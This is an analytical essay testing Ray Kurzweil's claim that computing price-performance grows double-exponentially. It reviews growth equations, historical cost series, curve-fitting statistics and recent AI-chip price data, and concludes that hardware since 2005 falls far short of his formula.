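Moravec (1999) tested several such assumptions in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, two years before Kurzweil's essay. The title refers to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who had predicted runaway progress once machines became more intelligent than people. Moravec scaled his quantities so that he needed no constants. In the middle column of the table, 1 stands for people working at a steady pace and V for the contribution of computers.

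| Computing power | Growth of knowledge, dW/dt | Resulting growth of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| V = e^W | 1 | exponential |
| V = e^W | V | infinite at a finite date |
| V = e^W | 1 + V | infinite at a finite date |
| V = W | 1 + V | exponential in the long run |
| V = W² | 1 + V | infinite at a finite date |

The assumption V = e^W means that each discovery multiplies computing power. Together, a sorting method that halves the work and a circuit with twice as many components make a computer four times as powerful. Moravec came to think this too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. He tried weaker versions, such as V = e^√W, but computing power still became infinite in a finite time. The growth became an ordinary exponential only when he weakened the assumption to V = W. Even V = W² led to infinity again. He got the square by supposing that knowledge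 raises both the power of each computer and the number of computers, which is the feedback Sandberg finds missing in Kurzweil.

Kurzweil agrees that innovations usually multiply each other's effects, so he calls his own assumption, V = c₁ · W, conservative. A conservative assumption should give a lower limit on the same kind of growth, but the more realistic assumption, that innovations multiply each other's effects, leads to infinity even with a constant budget, which Kurzweil considers impossible. He therefore needs either V = c₁ · W to be true or something else to limit growth, and he doesn't say in the appendix what that might be.

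### Networks and generations

The appendix also derives the double exponential without a growing budget, by way of networks. Kurzweil argues that a network of n users is worth n · log(n) in total, because each of the n users gets a benefit proportional to log(n). He carries this over to knowledge and adds a term of the same form to its growth:

dW/dt = W + W · ln W.

The solution he prints is W = exp(e^t), which belongs to a slightly different equation. The rate of change of exp(e^t) is e^t · exp(e^t), and since e^t is ln W, this equals W · ln W without the extra W. To solve the equation as printed, let u = ln W. Then du/dt = 1 + u, so u = C · e^t − 1 and

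W = exp(C · e^t − 1).

This is a double exponential as well, so the mistake does no harm to the conclusion.

The logarithm is harder to defend. Kurzweil's reason for it is that the internet becomes more valuable to him when it doubles in size, but not twice as valuable. A square root fits that reason equally well, since it rises by 41 per cent when n doubles. But replacing ln W with √W gives a term of W^1.5, and W then reaches infinity at a finite date. The same happens under the rule of Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of the Ethernet networking standard, that a network of size n is worth n². Sandberg shows that it happens even with the square of the logarithm. It is also unclear why the value of a network to its users should be a guide to how fast engineers learn to build computers.

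*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay about AI systems that help to build their successors, has a more plausible story for the same equation. Suppose that A researchers are at work and that each learns a little from the others, so that everyone's output is proportional to log A. The total is then A · log A. The essay also gives a general test for infinity. If a quantity A grows at a speed f(A), the time it takes to become infinite is

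∫ dA / f(A), from the present value of A to infinity.

For f(A) = A², this is a finite number. For A · log A, it is infinite, so growth accelerates forever but never reaches infinity in finite time. But according to the essay, the zone between exponential growth and infinity in finite time is narrow, and duplicated work or a shortage of easy ideas could easily push growth out of it.

The essay then finds a wider way in, which seems to be the best argument available for a curve like Kurzweil's. All of the equations so far assume that better computers speed up research instantly. In reality, engineers have to design a new generation, build it and put it to use before it can help with the next. If this takes some minimum time, only a finite number of generations can appear before any given date, and the result must stay finite too. Take the rule

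A(next) = A + A².

Once A is large, its value in each generation is roughly the square of the value before, so log A roughly doubles each generation. If the generations are equally long, A grows double exponentially over time. The same is true for any φ above 1, except that log A is multiplied by roughly φ each generation.

So φ has to be above 1 rather than exactly 1, but Trammell and Korinek think it has not been above 1. Each generation also has to improve on the last by a larger factor than before. In Kurzweil's formula, price-performance grew by a factor of 1.4 every two years around 1900 and 3.2 around 2000, and it would have to grow by a factor of eight every two years around 2050.

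### Neven's law

The other well-known claim of doubly exponential growth in computing dates from 2019, when Hartmut Neven, the head of Google's quantum computing laboratory, said that quantum computers were gaining on ordinary ones at that rate. Quanta Magazine's *A New Law to Describe Quantum Computing’s Rise?* (2019) reports how his colleagues noticed this. In December 2018 they could reproduce a calculation by Google's best quantum chip on a laptop. In January, with an improved chip, they needed a powerful desktop computer, and by February no ordinary computer in the building could do it.

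The claim combines two exponentials. The first is the 2ⁿ numbers needed to describe the full state of a quantum computer with n qubits, so each additional qubit doubles the work of simulating the machine by the most direct method. The second is the growth in the number of qubits over time. If n(t) doubles at regular intervals, then 2^(n(t)) grows double-exponentially, and so does the work of simulation on a given ordinary computer. Aaronson gives this reasoning in *Quanta of Solace* and calls the law a conjecture.

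The figure 2ⁿ follows from the mathematics of quantum mechanics. Specialists had known it for decades, which is why the physicist Jonathan Dowling, in *On The Dowling-"Neven" Law* (2019), called Neven's observation in some sense trivial. The growth in qubits is only a trend, and it needs backing as much as Moore's law does. If engineers added a fixed number of qubits each year, the computation needed to simulate them would grow as a plain exponential. Still, Neven's law has a sounder basis than Kurzweil's, because half of it is a theorem, whereas nothing in mathematics or physics fixes φ at 1.

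Neven's law also describes how hard it is for a classical computer to simulate a quantum one, which is a much narrower measure than price-performance. A quantum computer can be extremely hard to simulate without being useful. And 2ⁿ is only the amount of computation the direct method needs, and cleverer methods may need less. Google said in 2019 that its chip had done in minutes what would take the best supercomputer 10,000 years. Researchers at IBM replied that a supercomputer could do it in two and a half days by making better use of its disk storage.

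Neven has since claimed further support for the law. *The power of quantum computers grows at a double exponential rate*, a page of personal notes, quotes him as saying that Google repeated the 2019 experiment and that Frontier, by then the top supercomputer, would need a billion years to match it. That is 100,000 times longer than the original estimate, which was for a slower supercomputer. But it takes at least three estimates to show that the rate of growth has risen, because two give only an average rate. The number of qubits has grown slowly by comparison. It about doubled in five years, from 53 in the 2019 experiment to 105 in a chip Google announced in December 2024. Google estimated that simulating the new chip would take 10²⁵ years, but the qubits had also become more reliable, so their number does not account for all of the increase.

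## Measuring calculations per dollar and testing the shape of the curve

Nobody in 1900 recorded how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, so researchers have to estimate the figure from old price lists and speed trials, in a unit that also suits a microprocessor. A ninefold error in the 1950 figure can move Kurzweil's date for ten billion brains by 18 years, so the forecast depends on how people build the series as well as which curve they fit to it. Nordhaus built an unusually careful series for *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, covering 253 devices from pencil and paper to the personal computers of 2006.

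### Putting a clerk and a chip on one scale

Nordhaus defines one unit of computing power as the speed of a person who, by hand, can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80. Nearly all commercial machines before the Second World War only did addition, so addition speed is the natural measure for them. Burroughs, which made adding machines, reported in 1909 that a clerk needed nine minutes to list and add a column of figures by hand, and a minute and a half with its machine. But in a 1946 contest in Tokyo, an abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator at addition, finishing the tasks in an average of 75 seconds, compared with 120 for the operator.

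Addition is a poor measure of what later computers do, so Nordhaus linked different measures for different periods in a chain. From the war until about 1975, he used a formula that combines calculating speed with memory, word length and the time needed for input and output. For later machines he used benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programs that testers run and time on each computer. A chain like this can drift because small mismatches at the links multiply, but it held up very well when checked on simple arithmetic. A colleague had a 1.7 GHz Dell computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. By this direct test, the Dell was 470 billion times as powerful as a person with a pencil, compared with 410 billion times by the chained index.

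Tests of more complicated work agree less closely. Between 1992 and 2002, performance per dollar rose about 180-fold on WorldBench, a set of tests published by the magazine *PC World*, and nearly 500-fold on Nordhaus's index. The gap can grow much wider over longer periods. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) reports two growth rates that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom found in 2008. Instructions per second per dollar rose tenfold every 5.6 years, while floating-point operations per second per dollar, which measure the arithmetic that scientists mostly use, rose tenfold every 7.7 years. Over half a century, the first rate gives an increase of about 850 million-fold and the second about three million-fold.

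Benchmark results may also reflect better software. Gray attributes the yearly doubling in the performance of large servers since 1985 to annual improvements of 60 per cent in hardware and 40 per cent in software. With better hardware alone, performance would have doubled about every year and a half.

The length of the numbers matters too, since a calculation with long numbers is more work than one with short numbers. Gray multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so a 64-bit machine scores twice as high as a 32-bit machine of the same speed. Moravec's formula gives less weight to length:

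power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length/2] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8].

For a machine with a memory of about a million words, going from 32 to 64 bits raises this score by only 38 per cent.

The measured trend also depends on which machines are included. The speed of the world's fastest supercomputer doubled about every 13 months from 1993 to 2006, but the fastest machine of 2006 had 131,072 processors, so part of the gain came from building bigger computers. Supercomputers do much worse when measured by calculations per dollar. One that IBM sold in 2002 cost about 34 times as much per calculation as a Dell personal computer of 2004.

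A series made up of the best machine at each date can also overstate growth slightly. If historians know of ten machines from one decade and 200 from a later one, the best of the 200 is probably closer to the true best of its time.

Kurzweil divides a machine's speed by its purchase price. Nordhaus uses an hourly cost instead. He takes ten per cent of the price a year for interest and another ten per cent for depreciation, spreads the total over 2,000 hours, and adds operating costs. A $1,000 computer therefore costs ten cents an hour before operating costs.

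The difference is greatest for early machines, because a person had to operate them. Suppose a clerk in 1909 earns $8 a week, or about $400 a year, and uses an adding machine that also costs $400. By Nordhaus's rule the machine costs $80 a year, so the clerk and machine together cost $480 a year. If the price of the machine halves, its price-performance doubles by Kurzweil's measure, but the cost of an addition falls by only eight per cent. Counting the clerk's wage makes progress before 1940 look slower where it came from cheaper machines, which makes the later acceleration look greater.

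The total fall in the cost of computing differs by a factor of ten depending on whether it is measured against prices or wages. Relative to prices in general, computing in 2006 was 7.1 trillion times cheaper than computing by hand in 1850. Relative to wages, which rose much faster than prices, it was 73 trillion times cheaper. Speed alone increased by a factor of about two trillion. Nordhaus's abstract gives a slightly wider range across these measures, from 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion.

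Official statistics show far less progress. According to the US government's price index for computers and peripherals, the amount of computer a dollar buys doubled every 3.7 years between 1969 and 2004, whereas Nordhaus finds a doubling time of 1.4 years for almost the same period. Over 35 years, that is the difference between a 700-fold gain and a 50-million-fold one. The government's statisticians price a computer by its components and features, while Nordhaus prices the calculations. The price of a computer also covers much besides its processor (in late 2005, an $809 Dell contained a $218 Pentium chip), but this explains only a small part of the gap. Nordhaus calculates that if computing accounted for the whole price of a computer in 1965 and a quarter of it in 2005, removing the extras would raise the yearly price decline from 45 to 48 per cent.

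### A break in the 1940s

Nordhaus expected progress before the war and faster progress after it, but was surprised by how sudden the change was. It most likely came in 1944, although the neighbouring years fit almost as well. Until then, the best machines were only ten to 100 times as fast as a person, and the cost of a calculation had hardly fallen. The table converts Nordhaus's growth rates to doubling times and compares them with those from Kurzweil's formula.

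| Period | Doubling time from Nordhaus's data, in years | Doubling time from Kurzweil's formula, in years |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | about 115, not clearly different from no progress | 3.1 (from 1900) |
| 1945–1955 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 1985–1995 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

In a double exponential, the doubling time shrinks in every row. In Nordhaus's data, it falls abruptly in the 1940s, lengthens for three decades, falls abruptly again in the 1980s and then lengthens slightly. Kurzweil could fairly reply that the S-curves of successive technologies make growth speed up and slow down around the long-term trend. But six decades can contain only one or two such waves, which is little evidence for estimating that trend.

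It's also unclear how much we can conclude from the slowdown. Nordhaus could not explain it, and a second calculation, based on the typical machine of each period, spreads it over the 1960s and 1970s. Sandberg and Bostrom also found slower growth in the 1970s and 1980s, but they and Nordhaus both took data from a list compiled by John McCallum.

The figures from before the war are much less reliable. Nordhaus and an assistant found data on 32 technologies from before 1940, but considered the prices and speeds reasonably reliable for only 12. Estimates of these early machines' performance differ by up to a factor of three.

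The long series disagree even more about how much progress there was. Moravec (1998), in *ROBOT*, estimates a thousandfold gain in speed by 1940, while Nordhaus puts the total gain from skilled clerks to the calculators of the 1920s and 1930s at perhaps tenfold. In another series that AI Impacts examined, performance per dollar doubled only about every six years before the 1940s. Kurzweil's formula implies that price-performance rose about 6,000-fold between 1900 and 1940. If the true figure is closer to Nordhaus's, computing accelerated more over the century than Kurzweil thinks, but much of the acceleration came within a few years of 1945, so a smooth curve fits poorly.

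### How the choice of points can straighten a line

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), the Finnish computer scientist Ilkka Tuomi examined the evidence for Moore's law and concluded that it had never been valid. He argued that the law had survived partly because people chose data that suited it. A type of chip usually stays on the market for about a decade, and most charts do not explain which year of that decade they use. Someone who is free to choose the year can make an irregular trend look straight. For example, 16-kilobit memory chips became available in 1976, but a chart that dates chips by the volume shipped might place them in 1983. If the number of components doubles every two years, moving a chip by seven years has the same effect as changing its component count elevenfold.

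Even the definition of a chip affects the transistor count. In June 1998 Intel introduced a Celeron processor with 7.5 million transistors. A couple of months later it introduced another with 19 million, because it had begun to put memory on the same piece of silicon.

Tuomi plotted all of Intel's microprocessors up to the Pentium III instead of a selection. Their transistor counts doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, about every 33 months after Intel introduced the 80386, and about every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. At the popular rate of one doubling every 18 months, a processor in 2000 would have had about 1.4 billion more transistors than the Pentium 4's 42 million.

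Kurzweil published a reply in 2003, and Tuomi answered it. Tuomi's best point about the selection of data is that whoever chooses which machines to plot, and what date to give each one, can easily favour the trend without intending to. Kurzweil chose 49 famous computers out of the hundreds that existed. Computers often become famous because they were ahead of their time, and nobody can say whether the famous ones of 1920 were as far ahead as those of 1980.

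The best point in Kurzweil's favor is that his claim is about calculations per dollar, so counting transistors on a chip doesn't test it. Errors in dating machines also matter less on a longer chart. If the doubling time is two years, misdating a machine by three years puts it off the trend by less than a factor of three, on a curve that rises by 14 orders of magnitude in a century.

This is a good defence of the claim that growth was rapid, but a weaker defence of the claim about the curve's shape. Whether the line bends depends on fairly small differences between its early and late slopes, which a few misplaced machines near either end can change. A simple remedy for Tuomi's complaint is to set one rule for choosing the points and apply it to every machine.

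### Six series and four curves

In 2006, Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee published data on data storage, data transmission and calculation, measuring each by performance alone and by performance per dollar. Five of the six series start in the nineteenth century. Koh and Magee included a device only if no earlier one had matched it, so each series is a list of successive records. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of each series and judged all six trends to be roughly exponential.

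Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, reached the opposite conclusion from almost the same data. An ordinary straight-line fit assumes that the trend is linear and that the points scatter around it independently, and they found that neither was true. It is easy to see why records might not be independent. If one machine is far above the trend, the next record has to beat it, so that one is likely to be above the trend as well. Two such points are weaker evidence than two independent ones, and a test that treats them as independent will make the result look more certain than it is. Nagy and colleagues therefore allowed the errors at dates t and t′ to have a correlation of

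e^(−|t − t′|/ρ),

and estimated ρ separately for each series. If ρ is ten years, the errors of two machines two years apart have a correlation of 0.82, and those of two machines 20 years apart have a correlation of 0.14.

They fitted four curves to each series, where y is performance:

1. an exponential, log y = α + βt;
2. a two-piece exponential, which consists of two straight lines on a logarithmic chart, joined at whatever date gives the best fit;
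3. Kurzweil's double exponential, log y = ζ + e^(η + θt);
4. a hyperbola, log y = (1/λ) · log(1 + λ(α + βt)), with λ below zero.

Estimating λ from the data tests whether growth is exponential, because the fourth formula becomes the first, an exponential, as λ approaches zero. If λ is positive, growth is slower than exponential. If λ is negative, the doubling time falls each year by 0.693 times the size of λ, until it reaches zero and y becomes infinite. In all six series λ was negative, and zero was not plausible in any of them. Nagy and colleagues then tested the single exponential against the two-piece exponential, and again rejected the single exponential in all six.

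These results are strong, but the six series provide less evidence than six independent studies would. Performance and performance per dollar rise together when machines improve faster than their prices rise. AI Impacts also notes that Koh and Magee took much of their computing data from Moravec, whose figures Kurzweil used too. Nagy and colleagues kept the assumption that points scatter equally widely at all dates, although Moravec noticed less scatter in the 1990s than before.

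### Choosing between the curves that bend

A curve with more adjustable constants can usually get closer to the points, so closeness alone is a bad reason to choose it. Nagy and colleagues compared their curves with the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which includes a penalty for each constant:

BIC = k · ln n − 2 · ln L.

Here k is the number of constants, n is the number of data points, and L is the likelihood, meaning the probability that the fitted curve assigns to the data. A lower score is better. With 50 data points, each additional constant adds ln 50 (about 3.9) to the score, so it improves the score only if it makes the data more than √50 times (about seven times) as probable. The exponential has four constants, two of which describe the errors. The double exponential and the hyperbola have five each, and the two-piece exponential has six.

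Despite its larger penalty, the two-piece exponential scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, all except data transmission speed. The double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four of the six and came third overall. But the scores were so close that Nagy and colleagues declined to rank the three. They thought the double exponential might turn out to predict best.

They trusted forecasts from the two-piece exponential least, although it had the best scores. If the growth rate has changed abruptly once, it may do so again, and the formula gives no way to anticipate the next change. Unlike Nordhaus, they did not interpret the break as a technological revolution. The hyperbola has to fail before it reaches infinity, and the estimated dates when it would do so were too uncertain to be useful.

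Nagy and colleagues also suggest a mechanism that could produce a hyperbola. They suppose that an innovation has many requirements and arrives when engineers meet the last of them. If the requirements are numerous and independent enough, the arrival date follows one of three types of probability distribution. With a further assumption about how cost falls as arrival becomes more probable, one type leads to a hyperbola, one to an exponential, and one to slower growth. Because the mechanism allows all three, it gives no separate reason to expect a hyperbola, and they had to go back to the data to find out which one applied.

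### Why similar fits diverge

Kurzweil's own formula can show how little evidence a close fit gives about the future. The table treats that formula as exactly true from 1900 to 2000 and fits the other three curves to it over that period.

| Curve | Largest error between 1900 and 2000 | Calculations per second for $1,000 in 2025 | In 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling every 2.1 years | factor of 12 | 8 × 10¹¹ | 3 × 10¹⁵ |
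| Two-piece exponential, with a break in 1958 | factor of 1.9 | 1 × 10¹⁴ | 7 × 10¹⁸ |
| Kurzweil's double exponential | none | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| Hyperbola | factor of 1.8 | 7 × 10²⁰ | infinite from 2039 |

A statistical test can reject the exponential because an error of a factor of 12 is large enough to see on a chart. The two-piece exponential and the hyperbola stay within a factor of two of Kurzweil's formula for a hundred years, and estimates for early machines are less accurate than that. But in 2025 the two-piece exponential and the hyperbola differ by a factor of about seven million.

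Between 1900 and 2000, each curve's errors stay small because it has to fit machines throughout the period. After the last machine, there are no data to constrain it. In 2000, the two-piece exponential has a doubling time of 1.5 years, the double exponential 1.2 and the hyperbola 1.0. Those differences alone would make the curves diverge, and they also grow, because the two-piece exponential's doubling time stays fixed while the other two keep shrinking at different rates.

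Better data from the past, especially from before 1950, would help somewhat. Data from later years help much more, because the curves soon differ by more than any plausible measurement error. Nagy and colleagues warned that fits to past data are unreliable for this reason, and had begun to test curves on data not used to fit them.

### What R² leaves out

Kurzweil prints a different measure of fit on his charts, called R². It compares the curve's errors with the total variation in the data:

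R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean).

An R² of 1 means a perfect fit. On a logarithmic chart of computing, the data rise by about 14 orders of magnitude, so the total variation is huge and almost any rising curve gets an R² close to 1. If price-performance had followed Kurzweil's formula exactly throughout the twentieth century, a plain exponential would still have an R² of 0.976. With realistic scatter, at a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, all three of the following curves would look like excellent fits to a reader: the best exponential has an R² of about 0.962, the best two-piece exponential about 0.984, and the true double exponential about 0.985.

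R² also doesn't reflect where the errors occur. In a straight-line fit to data that bend upward, the points at both ends lie above the line and those in the middle lie below it. This pattern is the evidence for the bend, but summing the squared errors removes it. And unlike the BIC, R² has no penalty for extra constants. A high value shows that price-performance has risen a long way while staying close to the curve, which Modis accepts, but it can't establish whether the curve is a double exponential.

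### Three straight lines or one bend

Gray divides the same century into three trends, with doubling times of 7 years from 1890 to 1960, 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985, and 1 year from 1985 on. If the three lines met at two break dates, they would need eight constants, again counting two for the errors, which is more than any curve tested by Nagy and colleagues. A good fit from three segments is unsurprising, since enough segments could follow any curve. The investor Steve Jurvetson, whom Nagy and colleagues quote, warned that people can support whatever story they like by choosing the segments.

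Gray at least had a reason for his choice, because he divided the century by technology. We can test his reading by checking whether the doubling time stays about the same within each period and changes between them. Under Kurzweil's formula, it should shrink within each period too, from 2.1 years in 1955 to 1.4 in 1985.

Nordhaus's doubling times for the three decades from 1955 are 1.6, 1.9 and 3.2 years. Their average is close to Gray's 2.3, but they rise over time, so they don't fit Gray's reading well and fit Kurzweil's worse. Nordhaus and Gray also disagree about when the largest change occurred, though they studied much the same history. Nordhaus puts this first break in 1944 and credits vacuum tubes, which were replacing mechanical parts, while Gray puts it more than ten years later and credits the transistor.

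The two readings also lead to different forecasts. On Gray's reading, a forecaster in 1999 could expect price-performance to double every year for as long as integrated circuits kept improving as they had, but would have no prediction for the technology after that. Gray reported that some people expected the acceleration to continue and others thought it might soon stop. On Kurzweil's reading, the doubling time keeps shrinking even when the technology changes.

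Up to about 2005, all of these long series show computing improving faster at the end of the twentieth century than at the beginning. This finding does not depend entirely on the poor prewar data, because in Nordhaus's figures the cost of a calculation halved about every 1.9 years between 1945 and 1980, and about every 1.1 years after 1980. But nearly all of the acceleration within those sixty years came in the 1980s, and a single step up is what a two-piece exponential would produce. A forecaster in 2005 had good evidence that the doubling time was about a year, but no grounds in the record for expecting it to fall to 0.65 years by 2050, as in Kurzweil's formula, rather than stay at one year.

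## Checking the formula against hardware sold since 2005

Kurzweil published his formula in 2005 and fitted it to twentieth-century machines. Hardware sold since 2005 therefore allows an out-of-sample test, which compares the formula with data that were not used to fit it. For 2025, the formula gives 5 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000, with price-performance growing by a factor of 2.2 a year.

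The most useful record of what buyers got for their money comes from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry. It covers 24 AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon and other companies, from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. For each quarter, the group added up the peak speed of all the chips sold and divided the total by their purchase price in constant 2025 dollars. These chips suit the test because Kurzweil's figures from 2000 on assume the simple calculations that neural networks need.

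### The score at the end of 2025

To put all the chips on one scale, Epoch AI multiplied each chip's operations per second by the length of its numbers in bits, as Gray did. The unit is the bit-operation, and at the end of 2025 a dollar bought 1.4 × 10¹² of them per second. Multiplying by 1,000 and dividing by the length of a number gives the calculations per second for $1,000:

8-bit numbers: 1.4 × 10¹² × 1,000 / 8 = 1.75 × 10¹⁴

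32-bit numbers: 1.4 × 10¹² × 1,000 / 32 = 4.4 × 10¹³

Kurzweil's formula is too high by a factor of about 290 in the first case and 1,100 in the second. It predicted these two values for 2017 and 2015, so the hardware came roughly nine to eleven years late. This is lenient, because the formula gives 10¹⁷ for the end of 2025.

Kurzweil usually plots the best machine of each date, which delivers more computation per dollar than the average buyer gets. The best chip in Epoch AI's data is Google's TPU v6e, at 3.6 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar. If Kurzweil meant 2005 dollars, adjusting for inflation also improves the formula's fit slightly, because his $1,000 had the buying power of about $1,650 in 2025.

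| Hardware | Numbers | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Formula too high by a factor of | The same in 2005 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of chips sold | 8-bit | 1.75 × 10¹⁴ | 290 | 170 |
| Average of chips sold | 32-bit | 4.4 × 10¹³ | 1,100 | 700 |
| TPU v6e | 8-bit | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ | 110 | 70 |
| TPU v6e | 32-bit | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 450 | 270 |

The figures for the TPU v6e are somewhat too favorable. Google did not sell the chip, so Epoch AI had to use an estimate of what Google pays its manufacturing partners, which is less than an outside buyer would probably have paid.

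The gap is also growing. Price-performance rose by about 49 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 36 to 66 per cent, while the formula requires 118 per cent. A dollar bought 2.5 times as much computing in late 2025 as in early 2023, whereas the formula predicts more than eight times as much.

The other curves from the previous section, which fit the twentieth century as Kurzweil's formula describes it, can take the same test.

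| Curve | Forecast for 2025 | Against the 8-bit average | Against the 32-bit average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 8 × 10¹¹ | 220 times too low | 55 times too low |
| Two-piece exponential | 1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.8 times too low | 2.3 times too high |
| Double exponential | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 290 times too high | 1,100 times too high |
| Hyperbola | 7 × 10²⁰ | 4 million times too high | 16 million times too high |

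Kurzweil was right that a single exponential fitted to the whole century would forecast too little growth. The two-piece exponential, which Nagy and colleagues trusted least for forecasting, gave by far the best forecast. That was partly luck, because nothing in the fit guaranteed that the doubling time would stay close to its post-1958 value of 1.5 years for the next 25 years.

A forecaster in 2005 could instead have assumed a constant doubling time of one year, the rate Kurzweil then reported. Twenty doublings from the formula's 2005 value give 5 × 10¹⁶ for 2025, the same as the formula's forecast, because the formula's doubling time averages about a year over that period. The forecast therefore failed because the doubling time got longer, not merely because the second exponential was missing.

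### Longer comparisons

Three years is a short time to measure a trend, and the growth was uneven. Price-performance rose by only six per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. The measured trend therefore depends heavily on the period chosen, and only the second half of the record comes close to the rate Kurzweil predicted.

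Comparing chips several generations apart evens this out. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100, launched in 2016. The formula rises nearly 800-fold between 2016 and 2025.

An earlier study by Epoch AI covers 470 graphics processors, or GPUs, released between 2006 and 2021. GPUs do many calculations at once, which made them the usual hardware for AI. Their price-performance on 32-bit numbers doubled every 2.46 years, a gain of about 70-fold in 15 years, while the formula gives a gain of more than 26,000-fold. The GPUs with the best price-performance in the month of their release improved even more slowly, doubling every 2.95 years.

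The estimated doubling time has since fallen from about 2.5 years to 1.7, which a defender of Kurzweil could cite as acceleration. The acceleration may be real, but the two studies measure different things. The later one counts operations on shorter numbers, weights each chip by sales, and includes custom chips at cost. It also covers only one full change of generation at Nvidia.

### Kurzweil's own later figures

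In his 2012 reply to Modis, Kurzweil wrote that calculations per second per constant dollar had shown no slowdown and that the trend "in fact is speeding up, not slowing down". He supported this with a chart that ran to 2008. The new data from 2005 to 2008 could hardly have shown whether growth was still speeding up, because the formula rises 6.5-fold over those three years and an exponential that keeps the formula's 2005 growth rate rises 6.3-fold.

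In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil wrote that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation. His formula rises about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023, which is about 20 times the gain he reports. He nevertheless presents that gain as evidence that the world is still on schedule.

The book also puts the doubling time at about sixteen months, which agrees with an 11,200-fold gain over 18 years. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* he gave one year, so by his own figures the doubling time has lengthened by a third since 2005. Under the formula, it should have dropped to eleven months. The introduction to the 2024 book calls the long-term trend exponential and the line on its logarithmic chart "roughly straight", so he no longer describes the trend as a double exponential.

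*The Last 6 Decades of AI* (Kurzweil, 2024), a talk from the same year, gives the levels behind the chart as 0.000007 calculations per second per constant dollar in 1939 and 130 billion for a recent Google computer. The Google figure equals 1.3 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000, which is close to Epoch AI's 8-bit average and about one-eightieth of the formula's value for 2023. Slower growth since 2005 explains a factor of 20. If the 11,200-fold gain refers to the same computer, the remaining factor of four must already have existed in 2005. Dividing 130 billion by 11,200 gives 12 million calculations per second per dollar in 2005, or 1.2 × 10¹⁰ for $1,000, while the formula gives 4.9 × 10¹⁰. Inflation between 2005 and 2023 accounts for part of that difference.

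In the talk, Kurzweil mentioned a newer Nvidia chip that performs half a trillion calculations per second, which raised the total gain since 1939 to 75 quadrillion-fold. That is 56 doublings in 85 years, or one every 18 months. The recent doubling time is 16 months, so growth may have accelerated slightly over the period, but the formula's doubling time falls much more, from 2.5 years to less than one.

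### How a chart can look on trend

The 2023 essay *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* adds one new machine to Kurzweil's chart, AMD's RX 7600 graphics card, and concludes that his trend has continued "essentially unabated". The card cost $270 and performs 21.4 trillion operations per second, which is equivalent to 7.9 × 10¹³ operations per second for $1,000. That is about 1/140 of what the formula predicts.

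Such a gap is easy to overlook on Kurzweil's type of chart, because the formula rises by 21 orders of magnitude between 1900 and 2023 and a factor of 140 takes up only a tenth of that height. The equation in the essay was fitted by eye to the broad dashed band that shows the trend on Kurzweil's chart. The author could find no published account of how anyone had calculated this band. The equation therefore describes the band as drawn, and it reflects the machines only as far as whoever drew the band took them into account.

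One commenter asked how the formula would perform in a backtest, an out-of-sample test that starts from a past date. The author did not report one. Another commenter, a former chip designer, provided something close by listing how long each hundredfold improvement in performance per dollar had taken. The table compares these times with the formula's.

| Hundredfold gain | Years taken | Years under the formula |
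|---|---|---|
| First, from 1997 | 6 | 7.9 |
| Second | 9 | 7.2 |
| Third, ending in 2023 | 11 | 6.6 |

These times are rough because they come from a Wikipedia list of record-setting systems, but they get longer at each step, while the times predicted by the formula get shorter. The first was shorter than predicted, so someone who checked the trend in 2003 would have had reason to think Kurzweil too cautious.

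The author mainly argues that recent studies cover only one paradigm, the GPU, as its S-curve flattens, and that a new technology may bring computing back to the band. Nobody can rule that out, but price-performance would have to rise about elevenfold every year for four years to get from the average at the end of 2025 to the formula's 2030 value of 2.8 × 10¹⁸.

Jurvetson, the investor who warned that people choose segments to suit a story, has extended Kurzweil's chart to 128 years. It shows a 10²¹-fold gain in computation per dollar, with the lead passing from Intel's processors to Nvidia's GPUs and then to chips designed only for neural networks. Jurvetson recommends planning on another 20 years of the same. The total gain is weak evidence of the curve's shape, because a plain exponential that doubles every 1.8 years would also produce it. The marks on the vertical axis are a factor of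 100 apart, so a forecast that is 100 times too high would be off by only one of about ten marks. The chart plots only the leading machines, and its last point, for 2026, was still a forecast when Jurvetson drew it.

### What counts as a calculation, and whose price

The forum dispute was also about how to score a single product. The essay's table lists Nvidia's RTX 4090, a $1,600 graphics card, at 82.6 trillion operations per second, or 5.2 × 10¹³ per $1,000. A commenter replied that the card has special circuits for multiplying grids of numbers, which is most of the work in a neural network. With 8-bit numbers, these circuits reach 661 trillion operations per second, or 1,321 trillion if half the numbers are zeros in a pattern that lets the chip skip them. The highest rate is 16 times the one in the table and gives 8.3 × 10¹⁴ per $1,000. The formula's value for 2023 is 13 times that figure,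 the smallest gap under any count in the dispute.

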